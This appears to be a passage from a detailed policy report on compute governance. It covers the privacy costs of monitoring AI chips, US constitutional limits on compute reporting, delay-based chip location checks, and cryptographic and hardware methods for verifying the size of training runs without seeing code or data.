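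A classifier may also fail under new conditions. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on his own recordings. The version trained to recognise disguises mistook all of the chip's work reading prompts for training, though reading prompts is part of ordinary inference. The other version made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but it missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Differences in how the two studies recorded and processed the current may partly explain these errors.

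These errors affect privacy because each false alarm gives inspectors a reason to look into legitimate work. An alarm in Kimpson's system shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which could be a scientific simulation or an honest mistake. To find out what happened, an inspector would have to ask questions and might demand to see code or data.

The readings themselves can also expose sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari describe theirs as privacy-preserving, because power and temperature readings taken once a second contain no code, weights or training data. Much faster measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model had processed it. Their own classifier performed almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements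 a second, so a verifier could agree to record much less, which would reduce the risk to users but not prove that it had gone.

### Rules that need content

Some rules depend on facts that invoices and power readings don't contain. The 2023 executive order set separate reporting duties for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Training on DNA can use the same number of chips and much the same computation as training on novels, so a verifier needs to know something about the data to check such a rule independently. A rule that requires a developer to run a particular safety test also calls for more than invoices and power readings, because someone has to confirm which model was tested and what the results were.

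Cloud providers normally cannot answer these questions because their systems and contracts keep them from inspecting customers' code and data unless the law or a technical fault requires it. *Governing Through the Cloud* rejects giving providers direct access and suggests that confidential computing could instead let customers prove specific facts about their work. It also finds that providers cannot yet block a particular model without seeing code or data, although they can easily close a customer's whole account.

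Bans on particular uses are the most intrusive to enforce. A chip does much the same work whether it is helping someone write malware or a poem, so an enforcer has to examine the prompts and answers. The company that runs the AI service often has these already, and some companies look for misuse themselves. A government could require companies to do this without collecting everyone's prompts itself, but someone would still read or scan what users typed. Plan A's monitoring of inference in plain text goes further, because it gives governments access to that text.

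The surveillance objection is therefore strongest against rules about how people use AI and much weaker against limits on the size of training runs. To enforce those limits, a verifier can start with how many chips each customer used and for how many hours, then look more closely only at the few who could have exceeded the limit.

### What would the US Constitution allow?

Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that American law would probably let the government require cloud providers to report how much computing power a customer used, when, and who paid for it, but probably would not let it require them to break their own encryption to see what the customer was doing.

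The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, supports part of this distinction. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person had dialled, and lower courts have since applied it to internet addresses. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use in the same way. She thinks encrypted files are different because customers have deliberately kept even the provider out.

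The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak. Courts usually let it require companies to disclose commercial facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report, and Lu thinks chip-hours would qualify. In a 2024 draft rule, the Commerce Department also asked providers to report models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Providers would have to judge what a model can do, so Lu expects courts to examine this requirement more strictly. She argues that an order to build a way around encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because it would force providers to write code that contradicts their public promises about privacy.

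Her argument about code is the weakest part of her case. The best-known decision to treat encryption code as speech was later withdrawn, although other courts have reached similar conclusions. Many courts protect code that expresses ideas but not code that only performs a function, and a tool for decrypting customers' files might count as functional. The closest precedent, the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock an iPhone, ended without a ruling because the FBI found another way to unlock the phone.

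Legal protection for encrypted files is also uncertain. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the government from translating what it has lawfully obtained. Lu answers that modern encryption is closer to a lock, because nobody can guess the key, and that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data. Courts have not settled the question for files stored in the cloud, and they disagree about whether customers give up their rights by accepting a provider's terms of service. Even if Lu is right, a judge could issue a warrant for a particular customer's files.

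It is harder to say whether workload classification counts as a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they pointed a heat sensor at it to learn what was going on inside. A power probe in a data centre works similarly, but the ruling depended mainly on the special protection of the home. Cloud providers already monitor power use for their own purposes, which makes it easier to argue that the readings are ordinary business records. But if a law ordered providers to scan every customer's work for hidden training, a court might treat them as government agents and apply the Fourth Amendment to the scans.

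An automated flag might also not be enough to justify opening a customer's files. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to look at files that software has flagged as suspected images of child abuse but no employee has checked. The same question would arise if a classifier flagged a training run.

Lu's argument gives the least protection to information that is easy to collect, including names, payments and internet addresses. A government could therefore build a detailed record of who rents computing power without breaching the limits she describes. She also acknowledges that a regulator confined to these records learns less about whether a model is dangerous.

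## Can a chip's location be checked without tracking its users?

To enforce export controls, officials mainly need to know which country a chip is in. Delay-based location verification estimates this from how long the chip takes to answer a signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several ways of locating chips and found this one the most promising.

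### How does a delay show distance?

The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the round trip took.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

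The number has to be new each time so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of the speed of light. They have to travel there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Processing time is how long the chip takes to sign the number. The verifier should subtract only the shortest time in which any chip of that type could sign it, because each millisecond subtracted in error makes the chip look 100 km closer than it may be.

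Suppose that an operator declares a chip to be in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 5 ms, not counting processing time:

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is within about 500 km of Singapore, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 310 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, even if its operator says it is, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away and a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

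The 500 km circle also covers part of Indonesia, so one landmark does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia. More landmarks would narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every circle. One landmark is enough for an official who only wants to know that the chip is not in China.

A cautious verifier might also allow for radio links, which carry signals faster than fibre does. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on LessWrong, describes a version of the check that uses the full speed of light, 300 km per ms. The 5 ms reply would then put the chip within 750 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

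### Why does a slow answer prove nothing?

An operator can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one is compatible with almost any location. If the Singapore landmark receives a reply after 30 ms, the chip could be in Shenzhen or on the next street with a congested connection.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators should assume a chip is in a restricted country when a measurement cannot rule that out. Operators would then gain nothing by slowing their replies, but honest operators with poor connections would come under suspicion.

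Nearby landmarks reduce this problem. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and a common rule of thumb puts its effective speed at about 133 km per ms. At that speed, the maximum distance calculated from an honest reply is about one and a half times the true distance. A landmark can therefore show that an honest chip is outside a restricted country only if that country is more than one and a half times as far from the landmark as the chip is. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, Singapore easily meets this condition, but Tokyo, about 5,300 km away, does not. The round trip from Tokyo would take about 80 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 8,000 km of Tokyo, and Shenzhen is also within that distance.

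Location is harder to verify near borders. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side could rule out mainland China only if the reply took less than about 1.3 ms. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design paper with the same title as the IAPS report, recommends especially dense coverage there and near the border between the two Koreas.

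Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Ansari attributes a much lower estimate to IAPS, less than $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks. The highest figure, $12.5 million, is only about a tenth of the 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement unit, and chipmakers could pay it instead of BIS.

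### What have engineers built?

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers rented from Google as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier would not have to build its own network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the prototype "rudimentary". Neither source gives an accuracy figure.

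Researchers have published figures for locating other machines by signal delay. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested whether a cloud customer could check where a rented chip was. They timed signals between the rented machine and points on the internet with known positions, then compared the result with the location the provider claimed and with 11 false ones. The table also includes two earlier results cited in the unsigned design paper.

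| Target | Measuring points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machine, said to be in Sofia | 30 | Area the size of a continent, 9 of 11 false locations ruled out |
| Rented Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site, all 11 false locations ruled out |
| Rented Nvidia B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site, all 11 false locations ruled out |
| Machines in Europe | 80 | Typically within 100 km |
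| Machines in the United States | 450 | Similar to Europe |

Much of the difference in precision came from how far each machine was from the nearest measuring point. The point closest to the B200 got a reply in 0.79 ms, which by the formula puts the machine within 79 km. The best limit was 298 km for the V100 and 3,168 km in the Sofia test, which is too large to rule out Reykjavik.

These results are good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but they are weaker evidence that the method works near borders, because most of the false locations in the Sofia test were on other continents. Alpay and Alpay also discarded one measuring point for the B200 because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered position. A verifier therefore needs to check the locations of its own measuring points.

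The smaller errors depend partly on calibration. The design paper proposes first timing signals between landmarks, then using the results to draw a curve relating delay to distance that covers about 95 percent of them. Each landmark would then contact the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a reply down.

Calibration shrinks the circles, but it replaces a physical limit with an estimate of normal internet speeds, which an operator with a private fibre line could exceed. If a verifier assumed 133 km per ms, it would conclude from a 5 ms round trip that the chip was at most 333 km away, although a chip on a straight private line could be 500 km away. The verifier can avoid this error by using the physical limit to decide whether a chip could be in a restricted country.

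### How does Nvidia's software locate chips?

In December 2025, an Nvidia official described an optional program that would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported. The program would use the chip's confidential-computing functions and start with the Blackwell generation. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that it would indicate which country a chip is in, with accuracy comparable to other internet-based services.

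Nvidia made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. The operator installs an open-source program that reads data from each server and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service but cannot change the server's settings. The service also uses attestation to check each chip's firmware and configuration daily. According to Nvidia, this works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

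Neither NVIDIA's technical post nor its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a delay measurement. In the guide, operators assign machines to "compute zones", such as data centres or countries. Such a label is only the operator's claim about where a chip is, and attestation does not show that the claim is true.

Nvidia may also measure delays. It says that the software can verify location in BIS audits. But when it announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds in November 2026, it had not explained how it would do so, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Until it does, outsiders cannot judge how hard the software would be to deceive.

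An effective system could still be years away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates delay-based tracking as highly feasible but gives a timeline of two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald think it could be ready in about one year, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. The shorter estimates are plausible if a firmware update is enough. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key.

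### What does the check reveal?

The verifier learns from a delay check which chip replied, when it replied and roughly where it was. The verifier also sees the internet address the reply came from, which may identify the operator or its internet provider. The random number is unrelated to the chip's workload, so the check does not expose code, training data or prompts. It also does not reveal which cloud customer was renting the chip.

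The location of a chip in a data centre is information about the chip's operator. The cloud customer may be in another country, and end users may be anywhere. But if a researcher or small company has an AI server in their own office, the chip's location is also the user's. Even then, a check based on signal delay would usually show only the region, and the office is unlikely to move.

Regular checks reveal more than a single check. Combined with a register of owners, they would show how many chips each company had at each site and when it was expanding. Competitors would want this information, so the verifier would have to keep the records secure.

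How much a location check reveals also depends on its purpose. IAPS distinguishes confirming that a chip is outside a restricted area from finding a chip whose location is unknown. One fast reply may be enough to confirm that a chip is not in China. Finding a chip requires more landmarks and a more precise answer, which an export control official would not normally need.

Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a location check requires because Nvidia designed it to help operators run their data centres. Its readings include power, temperature, memory use and how busy each chip is, and it keeps data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period. Researchers have used similar readings to tell training from other work. By default, operators do not have to share location with Nvidia or the US government, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear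 sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). A regulator that wanted only location could require a separate program that collected nothing else.

### Would satellites or inspectors do better?

Satellite positioning can locate a device much more precisely than delay checks can, but GPS signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), delay checks are harder to deceive than GPS, radio tags or internet addresses.

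Some newer satellite signals, including those from Europe's Galileo system, carry authentication that makes them harder to fake. The operator would need an antenna, and probably a secure clock to stop someone from recording a signal and replaying it later. This equipment might be worthwhile for data centres close to a restricted border, where delay measurements are least useful. The verifier would also learn more, since a satellite fix can identify a particular building.

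Physical inspection can find chips that a delay check would miss, such as those that are undeclared or switched off. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as highly effective but consider only inspection invasive. Their ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried using delay checks to enforce export controls at scale.

Inspectors can be fooled too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a facility with dummy servers carrying manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors confirm serial numbers by having a powered-on chip sign a message, which a dummy server could not do.

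They also describe a cheaper alternative to a visit, in which BIS picks chips at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A small sample can reveal a lot. If an owner had diverted 5 percent of its chips, a request for 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Removing 60 chips would be a nuisance for an owner of 10,000, who might replace about 45 failed chips in a normal year. It would hardly matter to an owner of 100,000, because the sample would not need to be larger. The request reveals nothing about what the chips were doing. Embassy staff would, however, have to watch for forged serial numbers.

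Avellar and Grunewald recommend using these methods together. Delay checks would run continuously, and only operators whose chips gave suspicious results would face video inspections or visits.

### Could an operator use a decoy?

The most serious technical objection is that an operator could leave a decoy in Malaysia and move the real chip to China. This would fail if the secret key stays inside the real chip, because the decoy would have to forward each random number to China and wait for the signature, which would add a detectable delay.

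But if the operator could copy the key, the decoy could sign the number itself and reply on time. Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They warn that such attackers might be able to extract the key with specialised laboratory equipment.

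Their solution is to identify the chip by small physical differences left by manufacturing. In their test, a chip's processing units raced to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeeded served as a fingerprint. Before the chip was sold, the verifier would record the chip's results for many random inputs. Later, the verifier would have the chip repeat the race with one of those inputs, using each input only once so that the operator could not reuse a stored answer.

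Tee and Happel ran this test on 24 Nvidia H200s. They matched a fingerprint to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time when they used the better of two attempts. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same after transport or when the temperature changes, and a regulator would need to tell apart far more than 24 chips.

Timing is a bigger problem because each race took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the delays used to locate a chip. An operator who found a way to run the race 1 percent faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an operator could exploit a faster version, so their method cannot yet replace a key for this purpose.

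Alpay and Alpay also combine a physical fingerprint with a location measurement and argue that this prevents a decoy from posing as another chip. However, they timed ordinary network signals to the machine and took the fingerprint separately, so a decoy could answer the timed signals while the real chip produced the fingerprint somewhere else.

### What if the chip stays silent?

A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a location check, and smugglers often divert chips at this stage. Once a chip is in China, its new owner can permanently block the landmarks' signals. The check would therefore rarely locate a smuggled chip, but it would show that a chip that should be responding from Malaysia has stopped or never started.

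A chip's failure to respond is useful evidence only if the verifier knows which chips should respond. The verifier therefore needs a register of chips and their declared locations, and owners have to report when they sell or retire a chip. A rule could also set a deadline for a newly exported chip to first respond. Officials would then have a list of missing chips and their last known owners, which is more information than they usually have now.

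Some honest operators' chips would also fail to respond to location checks, because firewalls often block incoming signals and some data centres keep their most sensitive machines off the internet. Operators could change their firewall settings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* treats the offline machines as an open problem, and for now sites that have them would probably need inspections.

### How many false alarms would there be?

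No published test shows how often the check would wrongly flag an honest operator, but even a low error rate would matter at scale. If a verifier checked a million chips every day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. BIS officers take most of a year to make that many end-use checks.

The design paper recommends repeating the measurement over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious results continue. If errors on different days were unrelated, requiring three in a row would reduce the 1,000 false alarms a day to about one every three years. But errors often have a common cause, such as an internet provider sending traffic by a roundabout route, which could affect every chip in a data centre for weeks. The verifier could treat the resulting alarms as one case and ask the provider about the route before sending an inspector.

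The landmarks are another weak point. An attacker could flood them with traffic so that they stop working, or tamper with their clocks to make distant chips look close. Using many landmarks makes both attacks harder, and some methods of combining their measurements still work when an attacker controls a few of the landmarks.

### Who is renting the chip?

Even a perfectly accurate location check would not detect that a customer abroad is renting a chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers give each customer. They rate these audits as more invasive than delay checks because the auditor would see information about customers as well as chips.

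## Can a regulator verify what chips are used for without seeing code or data?

A regulator can use records of chip-hours to confirm that most cloud customers have not exceeded a training threshold. If a developer has enough chips to have exceeded it, the regulator can't tell from these records whether it did, because they don't show how much of the computation went into a single run.

An official who could see the developer's model and its training data could work out the size of the run. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 500 billion weights and the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is:

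6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

But developers often treat these figures as trade secrets, and the official would also need evidence that they were true. Researchers have proposed four ways to check the claim "this training run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP" without exposing the model or the data.

| Method | How it would support the claim | What the verifier sees | What the verifier has to trust |
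|---|---|---|---|
| Attested workload | Agreed code inside a TEE counts the operations | A signed "yes" or "no" and a fingerprint of the code | The chipmakers, their keys and the agreed code |
| Sampled recomputation | A second cluster repeats random pieces of the run | Whether the pieces match the developer's record | The second cluster |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves mathematically that the declared steps produced the model | The proof and fingerprints of the model and data | The mathematics and the software that checks it |
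| FlexHEG | A separate processor beside each AI chip counts its work | A signed "yes" or "no" | The processor, its enclosure and whoever made them |

### Measuring code inside a TEE

An attested workload would prove the claim in five steps:

1. The developer and the verifier agree on a short measuring program and compute its digital fingerprint.
2. The developer starts a protected virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a TEE. It contains the measuring program and the training software, and the processor records the fingerprints of both.
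3. During training, the measuring program notes the size of the model and counts the tokens.
4. At the end, the program calculates the total, compares it with 10²⁶ and releases only the answer. The processor signs the answer together with the fingerprints.
5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the agreed program produced the answer.

The verifier would learn that the run stayed below the threshold, but not whether it used 10²⁵ FLOP or nine times as much.

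A run of this size takes thousands of machines. Each would have to send its encrypted count to one protected machine, which would add up the counts. The verifier would also need to know that no machine was missing from the sum. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting the connections between chips in a way that shows which chips worked together. This could expose a developer who had split one run among ten sites and reported it as ten small ones.

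A developer could also split a run over time by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stopping, and declaring the next 9 × 10²⁵ as a new run. To prevent this, the measuring program has to record a fingerprint of the weights at the start of each run. If the weights were random numbers generated by an agreed method, no earlier training went into them. Otherwise the verifier can ask for the attestation of the earlier run and add the two totals.

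Verification by attestation depends on the chipmakers. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that anyone who holds a chipmaker's certifying key could produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys from current processors in an attack called TEE.fail.

### How does Nvidia protect a workload?

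An AI chip, or GPU, takes its instructions from an ordinary processor, or CPU, so a TEE for AI has to cover both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia and Intel do this. The Intel CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation, which covers its firmware and settings. Once this attestation passes the checks, the GPU and the virtual machine set up a shared key and encrypt the data and commands they exchange.

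A verifier receives one attestation from the CPU and one from the GPU. An operator who secretly used an unprotected GPU could not supply the GPU attestation.

Nvidia's H100, part of its Hopper generation, does not encrypt its own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). It also does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs, so H100s in confidential mode had to exchange data through the CPU, which is much slower. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink. The paper says Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, but no cloud company was offering the chips in confidential mode at the time of its tests.

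Confidential mode makes it harder for a verifier to count operations. Nvidia turns off its detailed tools for recording GPU activity in this mode because they could leak protected data. A measuring program therefore has to calculate the count from the model and the data, as in the example above.

### How much does the protection slow the work?

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, using one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. With the protection on, inference was about 1 to 3 percent slower when they had configured the software well, and 34 to 39 percent slower with standard software on a single GPU.

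Most of that larger penalty is avoidable. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command that the CPU sends to the GPU, and producing one token can take nearly 200 commands. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the researchers bundled the commands together. Standard software also made the GPU wait while each new token travelled back to the CPU, a delay the researchers removed with a patch.

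Training slowed more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and encrypting that traffic takes time. Two of the three training tests ran 11 and 13 percent slower, and the third, which used 8-bit arithmetic, ran 24 percent slower. A 13 percent slowdown would add about 38 days to a 290-day run. That delay matters, but it is much shorter than the 290 days that halving the speed would add.

However, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs thousands of servers, and Asad and Grunseid measured only one. Confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between GPUs and network cards that normally connect servers, so the data must pass through CPUs at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite measurements of 3 gigabytes a second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 between unprotected ones. At that speed, GPUs in a large run could spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. A new standard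 called TDISP would bring network cards inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers were not yet available for the server that Asad and Grunseid used.

### Can a developer prove how it trained a model?

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to an attested training run. Its system runs in an Intel TEE connected to an H100. It takes fingerprints of all of an operation's inputs and outputs, and the CPU signs the fingerprints. For training, these cover the model's design, the settings, the data and the finished weights. A verifier can then confirm that a particular dataset produced a particular model without receiving either.

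The data posed a problem because large datasets don't fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could swap records after the system had checked them. The system therefore takes the fingerprint of each record at the moment it reads it. But training software reads records in random order, and an ordinary running fingerprint would come out differently each time. The researchers solved this by multiplying the records' fingerprints together:

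fingerprint of the dataset = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n)

Here h turns a record and its position number into a very large number. The system multiplies these numbers together and keeps only the remainder after dividing the product by a fixed prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the records can be read in random order. If an operator changes a record or swaps two of them, the result no longer matches.

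The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, in about seven hours. Fingerprinting took 5.6 percent of that time, not counting any time the TEE itself added. It took at most 2.3 percent of the time when they fine-tuned larger models, with up to 8 billion weights, and up to 11 percent when they attested a model's score on a test. Attesting a single answer roughly doubled or tripled the time it took, because fingerprinting the whole model often took longer than computing the answer. Over a session of 50 prompts, fingerprinting took 4 to 11 percent of the time.

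The system could also help with rules that depend on training data. It can attest statistics about a dataset, so a regulator might learn what share of it was DNA sequences without seeing any of the data. The researchers tested only simple statistics about text, but they designed the system so that others could add measuring programs, such as one that counts operations.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still far out of reach. Even at full speed, one H100 could perform only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in seven hours, a four-millionth of that threshold. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training on many machines to future work, partly because one corrupted machine might spoil the combined result. They also assume that nobody physically attacks the hardware.

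### Can two organisations agree on a test?

The other trial concerned how people would use such a system. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, in which one side kept its model private and the other its test questions. The pilot used harmless stand-ins, with GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

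Each side first published fake material in the same format as its secret material. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program. Both sides read and signed the program, then encrypted the real model and questions and sent them to a trusted execution environment (TEE) with an H100 on Microsoft's cloud. The TEE ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly all the time writing the test and agreeing on it. With a real model and thousands of questions, the computation would take longer, and lawyers and security staff would probably want more than half an hour to approve the code.

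The pilot still let the researcher see the model's full architecture. That didn't matter for GPT-2, which is public, but a developer would object if the model were secret. The participants also found the technical details of attestation hard to follow. They asked for something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection.

### Repeating random pieces of a run

Sampled recomputation requires less trust in the developer's own chips. While training the model, the developer saves a copy of it at regular intervals and publishes a fingerprint of the whole series, so that nobody can change the record later. The verifier picks some intervals at random. For each one, the developer loads the saved copy and the matching data into a second cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats that part of the training and reports only whether the result matches the next saved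 copy.

Suppose the developer divides its 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 60,000 pieces of 10²¹ each. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed could repeat one piece in about 42 minutes. If 1 percent of the pieces were false, repeating 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. This would take about nine days and use 0.5 percent of the original computing power. Shorter pieces would be quicker to repeat, but the developer would have to store more copies of the model.

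But a developer who wanted to hide extra training could put all of it between two neighbouring copies of the weights, instead of spreading it over 600 pieces, and declare the interval as ordinary. Only one piece in 60,000 would then be false, so 300 random checks would have a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. The verifier could improve the odds by having the cluster compare every pair of neighbouring copies and repeat the pieces in which the weights changed most.

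Rounding also makes it harder to check a run by repeating it. GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits, so even an honestly reported run may not repeat exactly. The verifier has to allow small differences without leaving room for cheating.

The second cluster has to hold the real model and data, if only briefly. Gloria Z suggests repeating the work inside TEEs to keep it private, but then the verifier has to trust the chipmakers again. Even so, inspectors from both sides could guard 1,000 chips more easily than the tens of thousands in the original run. For inference, she describes a similar scheme in which a verifier picks random messages from a data centre's encrypted traffic and the operator has to show how it produced them. Researchers have demonstrated such techniques with a small model on a CPU, but not yet with a leading model in normal use.

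### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer would publish fingerprints of its data and its finished model, then prove that training on that data for a declared number of steps, starting from random weights, had produced that model. Each step takes a known number of operations, so the proof could also show that the total was below 10²⁶. The verifier would not need to trust the developer's chips or Nvidia, because a false statement would almost certainly fail the mathematical check.

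This method is the most private and relies least on trust, but it takes too much computation to use on large runs. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which a proof for a single training step took about 15 minutes for VGG11, a 2014 image classifier that is tiny by current standards. A large run might have 100,000 steps. Even if each one were as simple as a step of VGG11, producing the proofs one after another would take almost three years, and a training step for a leading language model involves vastly more computation.

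Other researchers have since produced proofs for fine-tuning language models, which means changing an existing model and takes far less computation than training a new one. Proofs also exist for a language model's answers, but Gloria Z writes that they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Faster methods may eventually make such proofs practical for small models or short parts of a training run, but a treaty drafted now could not rely on them for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

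### A guarantee processor beside each chip

The fourth method would build the verifier's measuring equipment into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guarantee processor that IFP wants to develop would work. The whole design is called flexHEG.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, and some of the activity inside it. To check the training claim, each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and send the count to the others in a signed, encrypted message. Together they would release one statement, such as that the run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the exact number. They could also confirm that no run on a particular set of chips had ever exceeded the threshold.

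Attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE) covers only one virtual machine. A guarantee processor would fix this weakness by monitoring everything its chip did, including work the operator had not declared.

Whether the guarantee processor protects privacy depends entirely on its software, because it can read everything and so could also report it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so that rival states and companies could check what it releases. The circuit that erases the chip's keys if someone tampers with the enclosure would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could also block forbidden work, but checking the training claim requires only a count.

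Nobody has built a working guarantee processor, a second processor that all of a chip's traffic would pass through. Ansari notes that this might slow the chip down, and that no published work has measured by how much. A flaw in the guarantee processor would also undermine every claim that relied on it. A cheaper option would be to adapt the counters that already record operations inside an H100. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined cheat, because Nvidia built the counters to find faults and an operator can reach them through the chip's firmware. They might be good enough for domestic rules if cloud providers cooperate.

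### Is any of this ready for a large run?

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggested confidential computing in 2024, when providers had no established way to check the details of a workload without access to code or data. In April 2026, Ansari still listed privacy-preserving verification among the tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade".

Later tests have weakened that assessment for small jobs but not for large ones. A regulator who trusts the chipmakers' security could now check which data someone used to fine-tune a model on one GPU, or what score the model got on a test, without seeing the model or the data. Protected training on eight GPUs is practical. No test described here covers a run across thousands of GPUs, which is the kind of run a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is meant to cover.

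Commercial demand may help close this gap. According to Gloria Z, Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services on TEEs to prove to users that company staff cannot read their prompts. An auditor could use the same attestations to confirm that a government was not reading them either. The companies have to solve some of the same problems as a regulator, such as extending a TEE over several GPUs and letting outsiders check secret software. But they designed these services to protect users from a dishonest cloud operator, which is a much smaller threat than a state that owns the data centre and is trying to break a treaty.

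### What about work that nobody declared?

An attestation can show that one workload followed the rules, but the operator can start a second virtual machine and run something else in it. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. By hiding 1 percent of that capacity, the operator could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days. That is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the fellowship behind her work.

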